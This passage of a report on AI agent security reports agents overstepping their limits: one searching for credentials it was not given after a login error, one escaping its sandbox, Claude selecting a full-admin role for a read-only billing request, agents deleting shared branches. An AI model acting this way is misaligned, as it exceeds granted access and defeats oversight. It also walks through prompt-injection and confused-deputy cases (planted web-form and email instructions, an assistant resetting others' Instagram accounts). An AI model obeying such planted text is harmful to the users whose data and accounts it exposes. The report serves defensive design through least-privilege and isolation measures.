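Because of that change, one common fix no longer works: having the agent use the asker's permissions instead of its own. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who may not open the personnel database but asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent answers because it has access to the database for administrative work. The query would fail if the agent used the employee's permissions. In the summary example, the agent already uses the asker's permissions, and those permissions make the leak possible.

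Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, describes a case of this weakness that Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. An outsider could put hidden instructions in a web form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that customer, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, which could make it send customer records outside the company.

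The problem can get worse when agents pass work to one another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for something else, such as a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user asked only for a summary. The payment system pays because it receives a valid credential confirming who is calling. It has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

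Vetting employees does help when only they can write the documents that an agent reads, because honest employees are less likely to plant instructions. But an agent that does an engineer's work will probably also read web pages, error reports and code from outside the company.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

Websites have faced a similar attack, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database may run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

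The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a cure. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts each new token from everything before it. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in theirs telling the model to approve it.

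Developers can label outside text as data, or train models to give priority to genuine instructions. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder but not to stop them, because language models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He has less faith in filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises against using them in systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

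People fall for forged instructions too, but an employee who found a request for confidential notes in the middle of a stranger's manual would normally wonder why it was there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests one reason models are worse at this: developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Training could help, but a well-trained model would still have no separate channel for instructions and would have to judge from the text alone who was asking.

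### When the answer is the leak

An agent can also leak information within an organisation. Kolhe retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in. A chief financial officer connects an agent to a Slack channel using the officer's own credentials. A junior analyst in the channel asks about the payroll budget. The agent confirms that the officer may open the salary files, then posts an answer showing everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

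The agent checked the officer's permissions when it should have checked the analyst's. But checking the asker's permissions is not enough. If the officer had asked the same question in the channel, the officer would have been entitled to the answer, but the analyst would still have seen it. That case would not meet the four conditions for a confused deputy, because nobody without the privilege made a request. Similarly, in OpenAI's GitHub incident, the model was entitled to use the result it had found, and the harm came from posting it where outsiders could read it.

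Kolhe proposes that software should check who will see an answer before the agent fetches any data, then let the agent fetch only what all of them may see. His reasoning is sound, but he has a commercial interest in this remedy because he works for Okta, which sells access-control software. Under his proposal, adding one junior person to a channel reduces what the agent can tell everyone else there. The remedy also depends on accurate records of who may see what.

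### The takeover of Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, outsiders took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. Meta had introduced the assistant in March, partly to help people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, in which an attacker told the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which the attacker could use to reset the password. The victims included the dormant Obama White House account, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, according to *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026).

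Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people. Its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The number of victims may be lower than reported. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the count for that state an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' owners. Meta and the hackers agree that the method failed against accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

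The case fits Hardy's pattern closely. The attackers had no right to change the accounts, but the assistant could start a password reset and did so because they asked. Experts told Reuters that this was prompt injection, though the attackers did not need to hide instructions in a document. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection, since Meta had connected the assistant to a process that could let someone take over an account in one conversation.

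Meta told Nebraska that the assistant itself had worked properly. It blamed a bug in a separate part of the software, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* accepts that explanation but still blames the design. A human support worker might have found it odd that a stranger was redirecting a celebrity's email, and companies that replace such workers with an agent need a software check in place of that judgement.

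Stack Overflow also claims that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. That is probably too strong, because a more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests. But no model can establish who owns an account from a conversation alone. The article's sample fix refuses any change unless the person has logged in as the owner, which would not help people who cannot log in. Checking against the address already on file, as Meta meant to do, suits them better.

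These attackers were outsiders using a public service, so the case is no guide to how often strangers mislead agents inside AI companies.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

If a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a developer can build the separation around it. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

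- A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short computer program.
- A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a date, an address or a summary.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

The plan for the engineer's request would be to fetch the document, summarise it and show her the summary. The hidden line would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot open the team's notes or send email. The line could make the summary wrong but could not add a step to the plan.

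Even with the models separated, an attack can succeed when the plan includes a risky step for good reasons. If the engineer also asks the agent to email the summary to the contact person named in the document, the hidden text could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy before each tool call. This resembles Hardy's remedy, because the information needed to authorise an action is attached to the data instead of coming from the account.

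*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants them in office-style tasks, while CaMeL's performance on the tasks remained comparable. This is better evidence than a similar result from a filter would be, because CaMeL's protection does not depend on a model recognising the attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the same separation to multi-agent systems, where one agent's output can carry planted text to the next.

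The design is somewhat less flexible because the privileged model has to plan without reading the untrusted text, so its plan can handle only the cases written into it beforehand. That works much better for a summary than for the stalled training job, where the next step depends on what is in the log. Someone also has to write the security policies, and an overly strict policy will block legitimate work.

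*DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with agents that delegate work. Trusted software turns the user's request into a grant, which lists the purpose, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. An agent can pass on only the same grant or a narrower one. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received permission only to read, and the payment would have failed.

The paper also proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. For example, an agent with permission to post on a public forum could post a secret there. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends combining such permissions with checks on the content.

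David C also mentions a simpler rule from a discussion on social media, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An agent that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do. This would have prevented the leak in the summary example, but The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, a coding agent that read one outside web page would lose access to the company's code.

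### Confused, overeager and misaligned deputies

A confused deputy does harm because a third party has misled it. An overeager deputy oversteps to get its task done, and a misaligned one pursues a goal of its own, without anyone misleading them. All three could leave the same log entry, such as a folder deleted with a valid credential.

The four conditions describe only the confused deputy. If a company could trace each instruction to its author and check that author's rights, it would catch the developer who planted a line in the technical document. It would still miss the overeager agent that deleted shared branches of code, because that agent's only instructions came from an engineer who was entitled to give them.

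Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text has a similar weakness. An overeager model can add an unwanted step to the plan even when it has seen only the user's request. A fixed plan still helps a little, because agents often overreach when they meet an obstacle partway through a task, and a fixed plan leaves less room to improvise. If the privileged model is misaligned, the separation doesn't help, because it only protects that model's plan from outside interference.

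| Remedy | Confused | Overeager | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Helps only if users write the material the agent reads | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Clearer requests | Little effect, since the harmful instruction comes from elsewhere | Often helps | Unreliable, since the model may ignore them |
| Checking the rights of whoever gave the instruction | Works if the system can identify them | No effect, since the user has the rights | No effect, for the same reason |
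| Separating instructions from untrusted text | Works well in tests | Helps a little | Little or no effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |

Narrow permissions are the only remedy in the table that limits harm from all three, but they still have to let the agent do its task. The agent with the stalled training job needed to free some disk space, and permission to delete old checkpoints would also have let it delete the ones another team needed.

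Checking each action before it happens could also catch all three, but the checker can make mistakes. In August 2026, Willison discussed an attack on Claude Code in which the classifier in auto mode allowed a malicious program to start. Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked the command. Willison agreed with advice to run unattended agents in an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. That advice is hard to follow fully for an agent that is supposed to do an engineer's work, because it needs some of the engineer's keys and someone has to decide which.

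## Least privilege and separate identities for AI agents

Least privilege, the standard rule for deciding which permissions a program should have, is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed it among eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The rule is that every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job requires. The military practice of sharing secrets only on a "need-to-know" basis is an example.

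Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They had people and ordinary programs in mind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who made the error or why. If an account has no permission to delete a folder, the server refuses the request whether it comes from a spy, a careless engineer, an overeager agent or an agent following a planted instruction.

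In the earlier formula for expected harm, H = N·q·h + M·p·(1−d)·k, least privilege lowers k, the harm from an unrequested action that nobody catches in time. It does not lower p, the chance that an action is harmful and unrequested, because the model is as likely as before to attempt one. In the invented company, agents contributed 1.0 of the 1.40 units of harm. If narrower permissions cut k to a fifth of its value, agents would contribute 0.2 and the total would fall to 0.60, compared with 1.00 under perfect vetting.

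Narrow permissions also limit the worst case, which vetting cannot do. An agent that can write to only one folder can ruin only that folder, however bad the model turns out to be. The total damage could still be large if many agents share the same fault, since a thousand of them, each with its own folder, could ruin a thousand folders.

### Three ways for an agent to identify itself

A company cannot give an agent fewer permissions than its user while both use the same login. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to remove unused code from an old experiment and check that the rest still runs. The agent deletes a file that looks unused, but a colleague's project depends on it. The colleague checks the log to find out who deleted it.

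If the agent uses the researcher's login, it can reach everything she can. The log records its actions under her name, with nothing to distinguish them from her own. She can stop the agent on her own machine, but the security team can't cut off its access without suspending her account or ending her sessions, which also stops her work.

The company could instead use a delegated token, a credential that identifies both the agent and the researcher it is acting for. When she starts the agent, a central service gives it a token that specifies what it may do and when the token expires. The log then shows that the agent deleted the file on her behalf. The security team can cancel the token without disabling her login. In a well-designed system, the agent can access only what the token lists and the researcher is also allowed to use.

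The agent could also have its own account, which is a type of non-human identity (an account or credential that belongs to a program rather than a person). The log then contains the agent's name, but it includes the researcher's only if the agent's software also records who made the request. Whoever manages the account can disable it, which stops the agent for all its users. The agent can reach whatever the company has given that account access to, which may be more than the researcher is allowed to reach. If so, she could get the agent to do things she is not allowed to do herself, as in the earlier example of the employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries.

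A separate account suits agents that work without a user. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes single-purpose service accounts, with no human identity attached, for agents that respond to security incidents, sort support tickets or review code. For agents that work for a particular person, *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends giving each agent its own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the identity of the user or system operating it.

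Saltzer and Schroeder call whoever receives permissions a "principal", and define it as "the unit of accountability". When an agent uses a person's login, the system treats the two as one principal. That weakens the second premise of the trusted-user argument, which relies on staff being accountable as well as honest. The researcher may get the blame for a deletion she knew nothing about, and a dishonest colleague could delete a file by hand and blame an agent.

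When thousands of agents run at once, many log entries carry the same agent name, so investigators also need to know which session each action came from.

### What the tidying agent needs

To tidy the experiment's code, the agent needs to read and edit one folder, run some tests and propose its changes to a colleague. The researcher's account would let it do much more. The account below is invented, but it includes only permissions that some technical staff at an AI company need.

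| The researcher's account also lets the agent | Possible harm | What the task needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit any shared code | Break other teams' experiments, or alter code that trains the next model | Permission to edit one folder, on a separate branch |
| Add changes without review | A bad edit takes effect before anybody reads it | Permission to propose a change |
| Delete datasets and checkpoints | Destroy the only copy of a result | Nothing |
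| Start and stop jobs on the cluster | Stop a colleague's training job, or use up computing power | One small machine for tests |
| Read model weights | Copy them somewhere with weaker protection | Nothing |
| Read internal documents and post on Slack | Show confidential plans to the wrong people | A way to message the researcher |
| Use the internet | Pick up planted instructions, or publish company code | Nothing, if the test machine already has the software it needs |

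The researcher might object to the third row, since she may consider old checkpoints part of the mess. Writing the list makes her decide this beforehand, whereas an agent using her login would make the decision itself.

Even with the narrow permissions, the agent could delete the file that the colleague needs. The damage would be small, because the deletion would stay on a separate branch until somebody approved it, and the older version would still exist. It would be more serious if the agent slightly changed a calculation while tidying and the reviewer missed it. The experiment would then give wrong results, and no rule about which files the agent may edit would prevent that.

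### Expiring credentials, narrow scopes and second approvers

Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password and may stay valid for years. The server cannot tell who is presenting the key. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs, where an agent or an intruder may find them.

A short-lived credential expires when the task ends or after a fixed time, perhaps an hour. A copy found in a log the next day is then useless, even if nobody noticed the leak. This matters because organisations are slow to notice. Anthropic cites a report by the research firm Ponemon Institute, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider.

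Expiry does little against an agent that misbehaves during the task itself, since it can delete a folder in seconds.

A credential's scope is the set of actions and targets it covers. A broad scope might be "edit files", and a narrow one might be "edit files in this folder, on this branch". NIST recommends tokens that work only with the service they were issued for, and points to newer standards that let a program request permission for one particular action. It also notes that narrower scopes have been technically possible for some time, but companies keep using broad ones because of old software and accumulated permissions.

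Cancelling a credential early works only if servers check it each time the agent uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about systems that save time by storing past approvals. Such a system may keep letting the agent in after the company has cancelled its permission.

Some actions are risky even within a narrow scope because nobody can undo them. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The Australian Signals Directorate used the case to illustrate its warnings about agents (ASD, 2026).

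Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy for such actions is separation of privilege, which requires two keys before a system acts, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause the harm.

An ordinary approval prompt doesn't provide an independent check, because the user who wants the task finished also approves the step. Someone else should approve it too, preferably the person a mistake would harm. For an action that affects a model checkpoint, that might be the owner of the training job that produced it. Two honest people can still both miss a problem, but preventing harm no longer depends on one person's attention.

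Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that ASD and its partner agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. NIST adds that people who receive too many requests start approving them automatically, so a company can rely on second approvals for only a few kinds of action.

Making more actions reversible can shorten the list of those that need a second approval. If "delete" moved files to a holding area for 30 days, most deletions would not need one. Publishing something on the internet can't be made reversible in this way.

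### The request for billing access

A case inside Anthropic shows how an agent can give others more permissions than they need. Somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. According to Anthropic, Claude chose a cloud role, a ready-made bundle of permissions, that gives full administrative control over the account. Someone with that role could probably have deleted servers or created new accounts, as well as viewed the company's cloud bills.

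The classifier in auto mode blocked the step because the role did not match the request. Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose that role. One plausible reason is that an administrator's role is certain to include billing access, while finding the right narrow role takes more work. Human engineers often grant too much access for the same reason, so the choice needn't be a sign of bad intent.

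The request was narrow and correct, so a more careful user would not have helped much, but giving Claude an account with fewer permissions would have. The account it was using could apparently grant full control, and an agent that can do that effectively has full control, since it could grant the role to itself or to another program.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, someone must check whether he has permission now, whether he can change the file's permissions, and whether he can change who is allowed to change them.

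Anthropic could give an agent with this job an account that can assign only read-only billing roles. The attempt to grant full control would then fail even if the classifier missed it. The classifier caught this attempt, but it misses some overeager actions.

### How companies manage agents' access

Most of the available figures come from an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the answers of 228 IT and security professionals. Asked how agents are identified, 31% said that agents act under a human user's identity, 43% mentioned a shared account, and only 36% mentioned a dedicated identity for the agent. Respondents could choose several answers, and many evidently work at organisations that use more than one method.

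The survey's best-known result is that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). In the survey, 32% said they could tell them apart "very clearly". The other 68% includes everyone who gave a less confident answer, so some of them may be able to tell most of the time.

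In a survey paid for by Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but 53% agreed only "somewhat" and 21% agreed strongly. Aembit also helped write the questions, and the results help its marketing. The survey collected opinions and did not compare agents' permissions with their tasks. About 18% of respondents reported not using agents, so some answers may not come from experience.

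The answers about specific practices are more useful because they leave less room for interpretation. Only 18% said an agent's access usually depends on its own permissions, while 23% said it depends on those of the person making the request. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. A fifth used credentials that refreshed continuously or with each use.

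Only 6% of respondents hold the user who started an agent responsible when it does something unintended, while 28% hold the security or IT team responsible and 25% the developers. If AI companies are similar, user accountability does less to control agents than proponents of the trusted-user argument assume.

A different Cloud Security Alliance survey, promoted by the identity company Strata (2026), found that 44% of organisations rely on unchanging API keys for their agents and 21% keep a live list of the agents they run. It also found that 28% could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems, while 69% in the Aembit survey agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to whoever or whatever prompted them. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since "all their systems" is a much stricter test. Neither survey is about AI companies, which may have better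 controls than average but also give agents more to do.

### What NIST is working on

The US government has no finished standard for agents' identities. In February 2026, NIST published a draft paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They mostly ask questions, including how an agent should prove that it may take a particular action, how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. They propose testing existing standards on agents inside organisations, including agents that write and deploy software, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

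NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The aim is a practice guide based on working examples. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as open for comments, though it had released a summary of those already received. (NCCoE is the NIST centre in charge, and "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI" in the project's name.)

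*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and foreign partners, lists privilege first among the risks of agents. It recommends strict controls on privileges, strong identity management and introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. AI companies give their internal agents research and engineering work that is hard to call low-risk, so the advice about privileges is the most important part for them.

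### Changes at AI companies after July 2026

After the break-ins, Anthropic announced changes to its containment, its monitoring, its models, and the rules for companies that test those models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

Containment is the change closest to least privilege, because a test machine without an internet connection cannot be used to attack a stranger's server. But Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake, so the models had internet access that nobody had decided to give them. A company therefore has to decide what an agent should be able to reach and also test what it can reach.

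Most of the OpenAI changes described earlier affect other parts of the formula. The alignment tests should lower p, the period of restricted use lowers M, and monitoring whole sessions raises d. These changes may reduce total harm more than narrower permissions would, but an agent that gets past them can still do whatever its credentials allow.

### When nobody knows what the task will need

The most common objection is that research is too open-ended for least privilege. When the engineer asked an agent to restart a stalled training job, nobody knew that the problem was a full disk, so nobody could have listed the right permissions in advance. Booth and colleagues themselves ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable".

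SpruceID, an identity software company, suggested in its comments to NIST that an agent should start with limited permissions and ask for more when it needs them. Each request should make sense to an approver who has not followed the task. The agent with the full disk might ask to delete four named checkpoints and state who owns them and when they were last used. An approver could check that in a minute, but would find it almost impossible to judge a request that said only "allow file deletion?"

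Requiring approval for new permissions works well if unexpected requests are fairly rare. If an agent needs new permissions every few minutes, the approver becomes a bottleneck or stops reading the requests. SpruceID would also let another authorised agent approve requests, which is faster, but two agents running the same model may share the same fault, so the second agent's approval would not count as an independent check.

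A second answer is to give the agent a lot of freedom in a place where it can do little damage, such as an isolated copy of the code. In its chat service, Claude runs code in an isolated container that lasts only for the session. Anthropic notes that this keeps the possible damage minimal but also limits what Claude can do, because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. An isolated copy would suit the tidying task but not a large training job, which needs a great deal of computing power and produces weights that also need protecting.

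### The cost in time

Narrow permissions take work to set up. In the Aembit survey, 17% of respondents estimated that login and credential handling for a typical agent takes less than a day of engineering, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, and 7% said more than ten. The other 32% did not know. These estimates cover credentials in general, so carefully limiting each one could take longer. An AI company that spent three days on each of 200 kinds of agent would need 600 working days, or nearly three years of one engineer's time.

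Giving each kind of agent its own set of permissions is practical for a large AI company. The work depends on the number of kinds of agent, not the number of copies, because thousands of agents that tidy code can share one set.

Delay during the work may be the bigger drawback. An agent that asks for access at midnight waits until morning, which matters to a company trying to release a model before its competitors. Staff also get round controls that slow them down. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles, so that people would apply protections "routinely and automatically". A company could offer ready-made sets of permissions, so that choosing one called "tidy code" takes a researcher less effort than giving the agent their own login.

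### Harm from permitted steps

An agent's permissions can look harmless and still allow something harmful. Suppose the tidying agent may edit only the experiment's folder and has no permission to read model weights, but the cluster automatically runs the newest code from that folder every night, using an account that can read them. If nobody reviews the edits first, the agent can write code that reads the weights, and the cluster will run it.

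Information can combine in the same way. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has gathered from several sources. A purchase order for chips, a hiring plan and a staff calendar may each be open to everyone at a company, but a summary of all three might reveal when the company will train its next model.

One reply is to ask the O'Hara question about the whole system: what could this agent cause, including through programs that act on its output? Software can trace many of these routes if someone has recorded which programs run which code. A company can also stop an agent from combining certain actions, such as reading a confidential document and then posting publicly.

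Neither method will find everything, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of permissions. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three, while an agent with five has ten of each. This objection is therefore a reason to shorten the list of permissions, though a short list can't guarantee safety.

### Credentials the agent was not given

A capable agent may also look for credentials that nobody gave it. NIST warns that even with strict limits, an agent may exploit software flaws or find orphaned credentials, which still work but are no longer managed by anyone. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent searched for other credentials after a login error. Tight permissions cause more such errors, so they could lead some models to search more.

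Companies can limit the working credentials an agent might find by cancelling old accounts, keeping keys out of files and using credentials that expire quickly. NIST also recommends tokens that work only with a second secret, which stays with the rightful holder. An agent that copies such a token from a log cannot use it. This doesn't help if the agent runs on the machine where the second secret is kept.

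Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a safeguard against mistakes provides little protection if somebody can deliberately bypass it. The tidying agent could obtain most of the researcher's permissions, even with a narrow token, if it runs on her laptop and can read her saved passwords there. A company estimating k should therefore count what the agent could obtain as well as what it was given. Running the agent in a sandbox without her files would put the passwords out of its reach, unless it found a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

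## Whether trusted experts give models more freedom

An agent's permissions limit what it can do, but its user often decides how much of that it may do without asking. In the invented company described earlier, trust in staff led to looser supervision, which outweighed the benefit of vetting. Whether this happens in real companies depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that people loosen an agent's settings as they gain experience, that staff at AI companies loosen them more than outsiders do, and that the companies relax safeguards for their own staff. There is fairly good evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second. The evidence on the third comes mostly from the companies themselves.

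### Experienced users of Claude Code

In early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by their number of previous sessions. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in over 40%.

The increase was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust. But Anthropic also says that some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start and taken a while to change the default.

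People with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Users who distrusted the agent had probably given up long before their 750th session. Some of the increase may therefore come from cautious people leaving rather than from anyone becoming less cautious.

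Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study by Anthropic, looked at how well users understood the task rather than how long they had used the tool. A model read about 400,000 sessions and rated each user's understanding on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. Each prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude in novice sessions, compared with 12 in expert sessions.

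Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. When the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That is about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment. Experts also write more precise instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs to ask a question. An expert could therefore hand over more work per prompt without trusting the agent any more than a novice does.

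### Settings that remove the prompts

Many users loosen their control over the agent. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, and they can do almost anything the user can. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

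In the same data, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

These figures do not separate users by experience, so they cannot show that experience makes people loosen their settings. The 62% includes anyone who loosened their settings even once. Some of the sessions in bypass mode may also have been quite safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against skipping permissions outside isolated environments, but the company has not published how many users follow this advice. It released the settings data to promote auto mode, though counts are harder to slant than opinions.

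People may also loosen settings because they are tired of permission prompts, whatever they think of the model. Anthropic says many users write broad rules for convenience. At Gusto, a payroll software company that now uses auto mode, constant prompts had been pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Vetting gives little protection against this, because honest employees get tired of prompts too.

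The effect of experience will be harder to measure from now on. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default, so even a beginner may see few permission prompts from the first day.

### Whether staff go further than outsiders

Anthropic (2025) compared its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025, using 200,000 transcripts in total. On average, the longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2 actions, while the number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task complexity also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

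The trend continued. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Anthropic's study of autonomy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that staff had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude steadily less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended work.

The obvious explanation is that the models improved and needed less help. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, compared with about 26% six months earlier. But the success rate partly depends on how much staff correct, because a Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. An employee who stopped checking would make fewer corrections, so some sessions might count as successes only because nobody noticed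 the faults.

OpenAI's staff also delegate a lot to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once had also grown.

Even a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could follow only about a third of that work in real time. But OpenAI's researchers still supervised their agents. Over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

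None of these figures compares staff with outside users, and no direct comparison seems to be public. The longest runs in Anthropic's internal sessions averaged 21.2 actions, while expert users in the wider study averaged 12 actions per prompt. This difference is very weak evidence that staff give Claude more freedom, because the internal figure counts only the longest run in each session and the other is an average across runs.

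Other figures suggest the opposite. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, or roughly 0.36 times in a typical session of about four turns. Staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025. Staff probably were not nine times as watchful, and the internal count may include many kinds of human input besides interruptions.

The closest available comparison is between default settings. In August 2026, auto mode was the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, while customers on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in. The company chose these defaults, so they don't show what individual employees prefer. Auto mode requires fewer human approvals, but a classifier still checks actions.

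Staff may be more careful than outsiders in some ways. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, because they still had to guide Claude and check its output. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. But respondents were not anonymous, were assessing their employer's own product, and differed in what they meant by "fully delegate".

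### Safeguards that companies relax for staff

AI companies let some employees use models with weaker safeguards, for good reason. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the model refuses to answer, the testers can't tell whether it has the knowledge, and an outsider might later find a way round the refusal. So the testers need a helpful-only version, which will answer. Anthropic tested several such versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its development, alongside versions with the usual safety training.

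Some AI companies say they limit which employees can use unrestricted models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of AI companies, two companies said they restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. The companies answered by ticking options from a list, so their answers give little information about how many people get access or how closely anyone examines the applications.

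Companies can also place restrictions on customers that may not apply to staff. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, but everyone else should be able to. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible. It is unclear whether its own researchers were exempt, but they probably needed to be for at least some of their work, since their job is to develop advanced AI.

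The trusted-user argument is strongest for misuse. Refusals mainly stop people from getting dangerous help, so it makes sense to relax them for vetted testers, who were chosen partly for their honesty. But relaxing them may also affect what the model does on its own initiative. The hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack showed that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can depend strongly on its setup. A setup that is acceptable because the testers are honest can therefore raise p, the chance of a harmful action that no tester requested.

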